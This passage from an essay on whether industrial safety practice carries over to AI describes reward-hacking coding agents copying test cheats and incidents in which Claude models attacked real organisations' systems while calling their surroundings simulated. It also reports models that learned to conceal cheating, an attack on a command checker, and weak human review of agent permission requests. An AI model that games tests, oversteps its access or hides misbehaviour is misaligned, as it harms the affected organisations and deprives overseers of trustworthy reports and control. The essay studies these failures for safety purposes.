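This reply is convincing about companies and users but weaker about the AI system itself. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that the people running a system are "acting in good faith to avoid failure". That is usually true of a machine operator, who wants to finish the job uninjured. The two sides dispute whether it would be true of an advanced AI system. Kroll and colleagues also decline to discuss hypothetical future inventions, so they mostly set the bridge argument aside rather than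 answer it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety research is a natural extension of older safety practice. One of the four main groups of topics was attacks and defences, so researchers have studied intelligent opponents. But of the eight types of risk in the review, the least common was undesirable behaviour by the system itself, including resistance to correction. The search ended in November 2023 and the balance may have changed since, but it suggests that established practice had much more to offer against outside attackers than against an adversarial component within the system.

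Some AI researchers expect ordinary engineering to be enough. Rohin Shah, whom the LessWrong post quotes, argues that people who understand AI better are more likely to build systems that do what they want. Yann LeCun says designers would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave out a way of correcting a system's objective when it behaves badly. Factories similarly improve their guards after something goes wrong. This approach works as long as someone notices the first failures and can still correct the system afterwards.

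### Are AI systems like operators?

Experience with human operators applies to AI systems only as far as those systems resemble the operators. Operators usually share the danger, adapt slowly and only partially to safety measures, have familiar motives, leave accident records, and rarely coordinate with one another.

A driver who follows too closely may be killed, but an AI agent that deletes a company's database loses nothing, so any restraint on the agent has to come from its training or from outside controls. Fear of injury is an imperfect restraint even for people, since most of the German operators working with defeated devices did not feel unsafe.

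Agents can also change their behaviour much faster. The Tesla drivers took weeks to learn how long they could ignore a reminder. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct program could pass it. Agents could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. Their instructions forbade them to write code that merely produced the answer the test wanted. Some agents could first read a shared record of their teammates' work:

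| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat that the tests had accepted | 94% |

The figures come from several experiments, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A partial response is a reasonable first guess for drivers, but AI models vary too much for any such guess, so someone has to test each model in conditions like those of its actual use.

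However, the motives in these experiments were familiar. Like a setter at a milling machine with no setting mode, the agents had to break the rule or leave the job undone. Telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not told this. A designer who scored the incentive to cheat, as designers do for machine guards, could have predicted this.

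The remedies carry over too. A developer can repair the test or make it acceptable for the agent to stop. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, takes the second approach by requiring them to fail a task rather than work around the rules. But the code is still only a written instruction, and Vaid's agents also had an instruction.

An AI system's motives are harder to learn by asking it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

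Anthropic at first accepted that explanation, then withdrew it. When its researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Operators do this too, as the man at Soreq did when he believed the indicator and silenced the alarm. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, so these models, like most operators who defeat a guard, seem to have been trying to finish the task.

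AI has a clear advantage over factories in learning from past failures, because an agent can leave a transcript of everything it does, including when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But the records are useful only if the search picks out what matters. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents because it left out some of the tests with internet access. And no archive helps with the kind of failure the bridge argument is about, one so severe that nobody can correct the system afterwards.

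Operators learn to defeat guards from one another, but the practice doesn't spread through a whole workforce at once. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated. The cheating on the first problem spread by imitation, not through a joint plan, and Anthropic also found no attempt at coordination in its incidents.

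Imitation and shared weaknesses can still defeat several layers of protection at once. If three checkers each miss one dangerous action in ten, together they miss one in 1,000 if they are independent, but they may miss one in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. The door lock and warning lights in San Salvador also shared a weakness.

Agents can spread good behaviour as well. In one of Vaid's team experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning, and only 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted. This resembles the German finding that workers defeat safeguards on more machines where managers tolerate it.

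### Testing and retraining

Researchers can put an AI model in the same situation a hundred times and change one detail each time, which is impossible with the operator in South Kirkby. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

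Reruns also show when a good outcome was luck. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it detected that the internet was real, but in most reruns it carried on. An investigator with only the original case might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

Developers can then retrain the model, and the change reaches every copy. In a rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30%. Anthropic also found that more training on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning, though it could not identify a single cause of the problem.

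Developers can also run far more tests on a model than on a person. To show with 95% confidence that a harmful action occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without one. That many runs are feasible for many AI tasks but not for a machine operator. The result applies only if the system behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

There are reasons to doubt that this experience carries over to AI systems. Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. In the rebuilt scenario, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their 30% rate may not apply to real systems. Vaid also cites research in which models penalised for cheating learned to conceal it, so a lower measured rate after retraining can mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides more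 of its misbehaviour.

### Assuming an intelligent opponent

Security engineers already design for people who search for flaws. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who contrasts ordinary engineering with thinking about "how things can be made to fail". A security analyst has to ask whether somebody could make separate failures coincide, whereas a safety analyst may multiply their probabilities to estimate how often they will.

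Some of the advice that works for drivers changes for AI systems. Drivers rarely know about the beam inside a car door, but a designer can't count on an AI system failing to notice a safeguard. The average result of many tests is also less informative than the worst result a skilled attacker can produce.

Anthropic used this approach on an automatic checker that blocks dangerous commands by its coding agent, Claude Code. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker and shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened it. Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share that the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%. At that rate, an opponent who could make ten independent attempts would get at least one past the checker about half the time, so limiting the number of attempts is as important as improving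 the checker. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row.

People can apply security thinking to today's systems without believing they are enemies. One commenter on the LessWrong post argues that the aim should be to avoid ever creating a powerful opponent, which calls for very low failure rates while systems are still manageable. Conventional engineering can help a lot with that. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as intended.

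### People who approve what agents do

Coding agents often ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. That person's behavior can adapt too. Kroll and colleagues warn that people who serve as backups to automation become complacent, as drivers using partial automation do, and then take the blame when it fails.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. About 62% of users have at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

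Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people stop a dangerous request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use an AI agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

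The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also promoting its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, only a very large correction would raise 13.6% to a reliable level of protection.

Independent evidence suggests that people focus their attention on what looks risky. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 34% had become less careful over time and 21% approved requests by default, but 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

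Also, 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. This is risk compensation, and it is sensible if the isolation works. In Anthropic's four incidents, the isolation did not work, though the tests had been set up on the assumption that it did.

People switch off permission requests because the requests interrupt their work, which is much the same reason operators defeat guards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. As with factory accidents, judging the risk from this share requires knowing how often people work that way. If a quarter of all work ran with requests switched off, as Anthropic's figure for sessions might suggest, the relative risk would be only about 1.1. But the two figures come from different groups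 of users, and people may switch requests off mainly for safer jobs.

Asking reviewers to approve more actions can lead them to catch fewer dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds and approves the dangerous one out of habit. Suppose a filter handles most of the routine requests but wrongly approves one dangerous command in ten. If the shorter list keeps reviewers stopping 17% of the dangerous commands they see, the rate Anthropic measured early in a session, they stop about 15% of all dangerous commands, three times as many as tired reviewers who see everything.

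Isolating the agent is another way to reduce the nuisance of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside an isolated environment cut these requests by 84%. Advice on machine guards likewise recommends reducing the nuisance before installing switches that are harder to defeat.

Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which cut the average number of requests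 from 18 to about 11.

The people with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for those who decided every time. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this, and the two designs differed in other ways.

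Participants in both groups still did far better than Anthropic's testers. The participants saw few requests, and each described an everyday action such as spending money, while a programmer may have to judge a line of code. A designer can measure how well people supervise a particular agent by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and counting the refusals. If the designer expects reviewers to stop 90 out of 100 dangerous commands but they stop only 14, 86 get through instead of 10.
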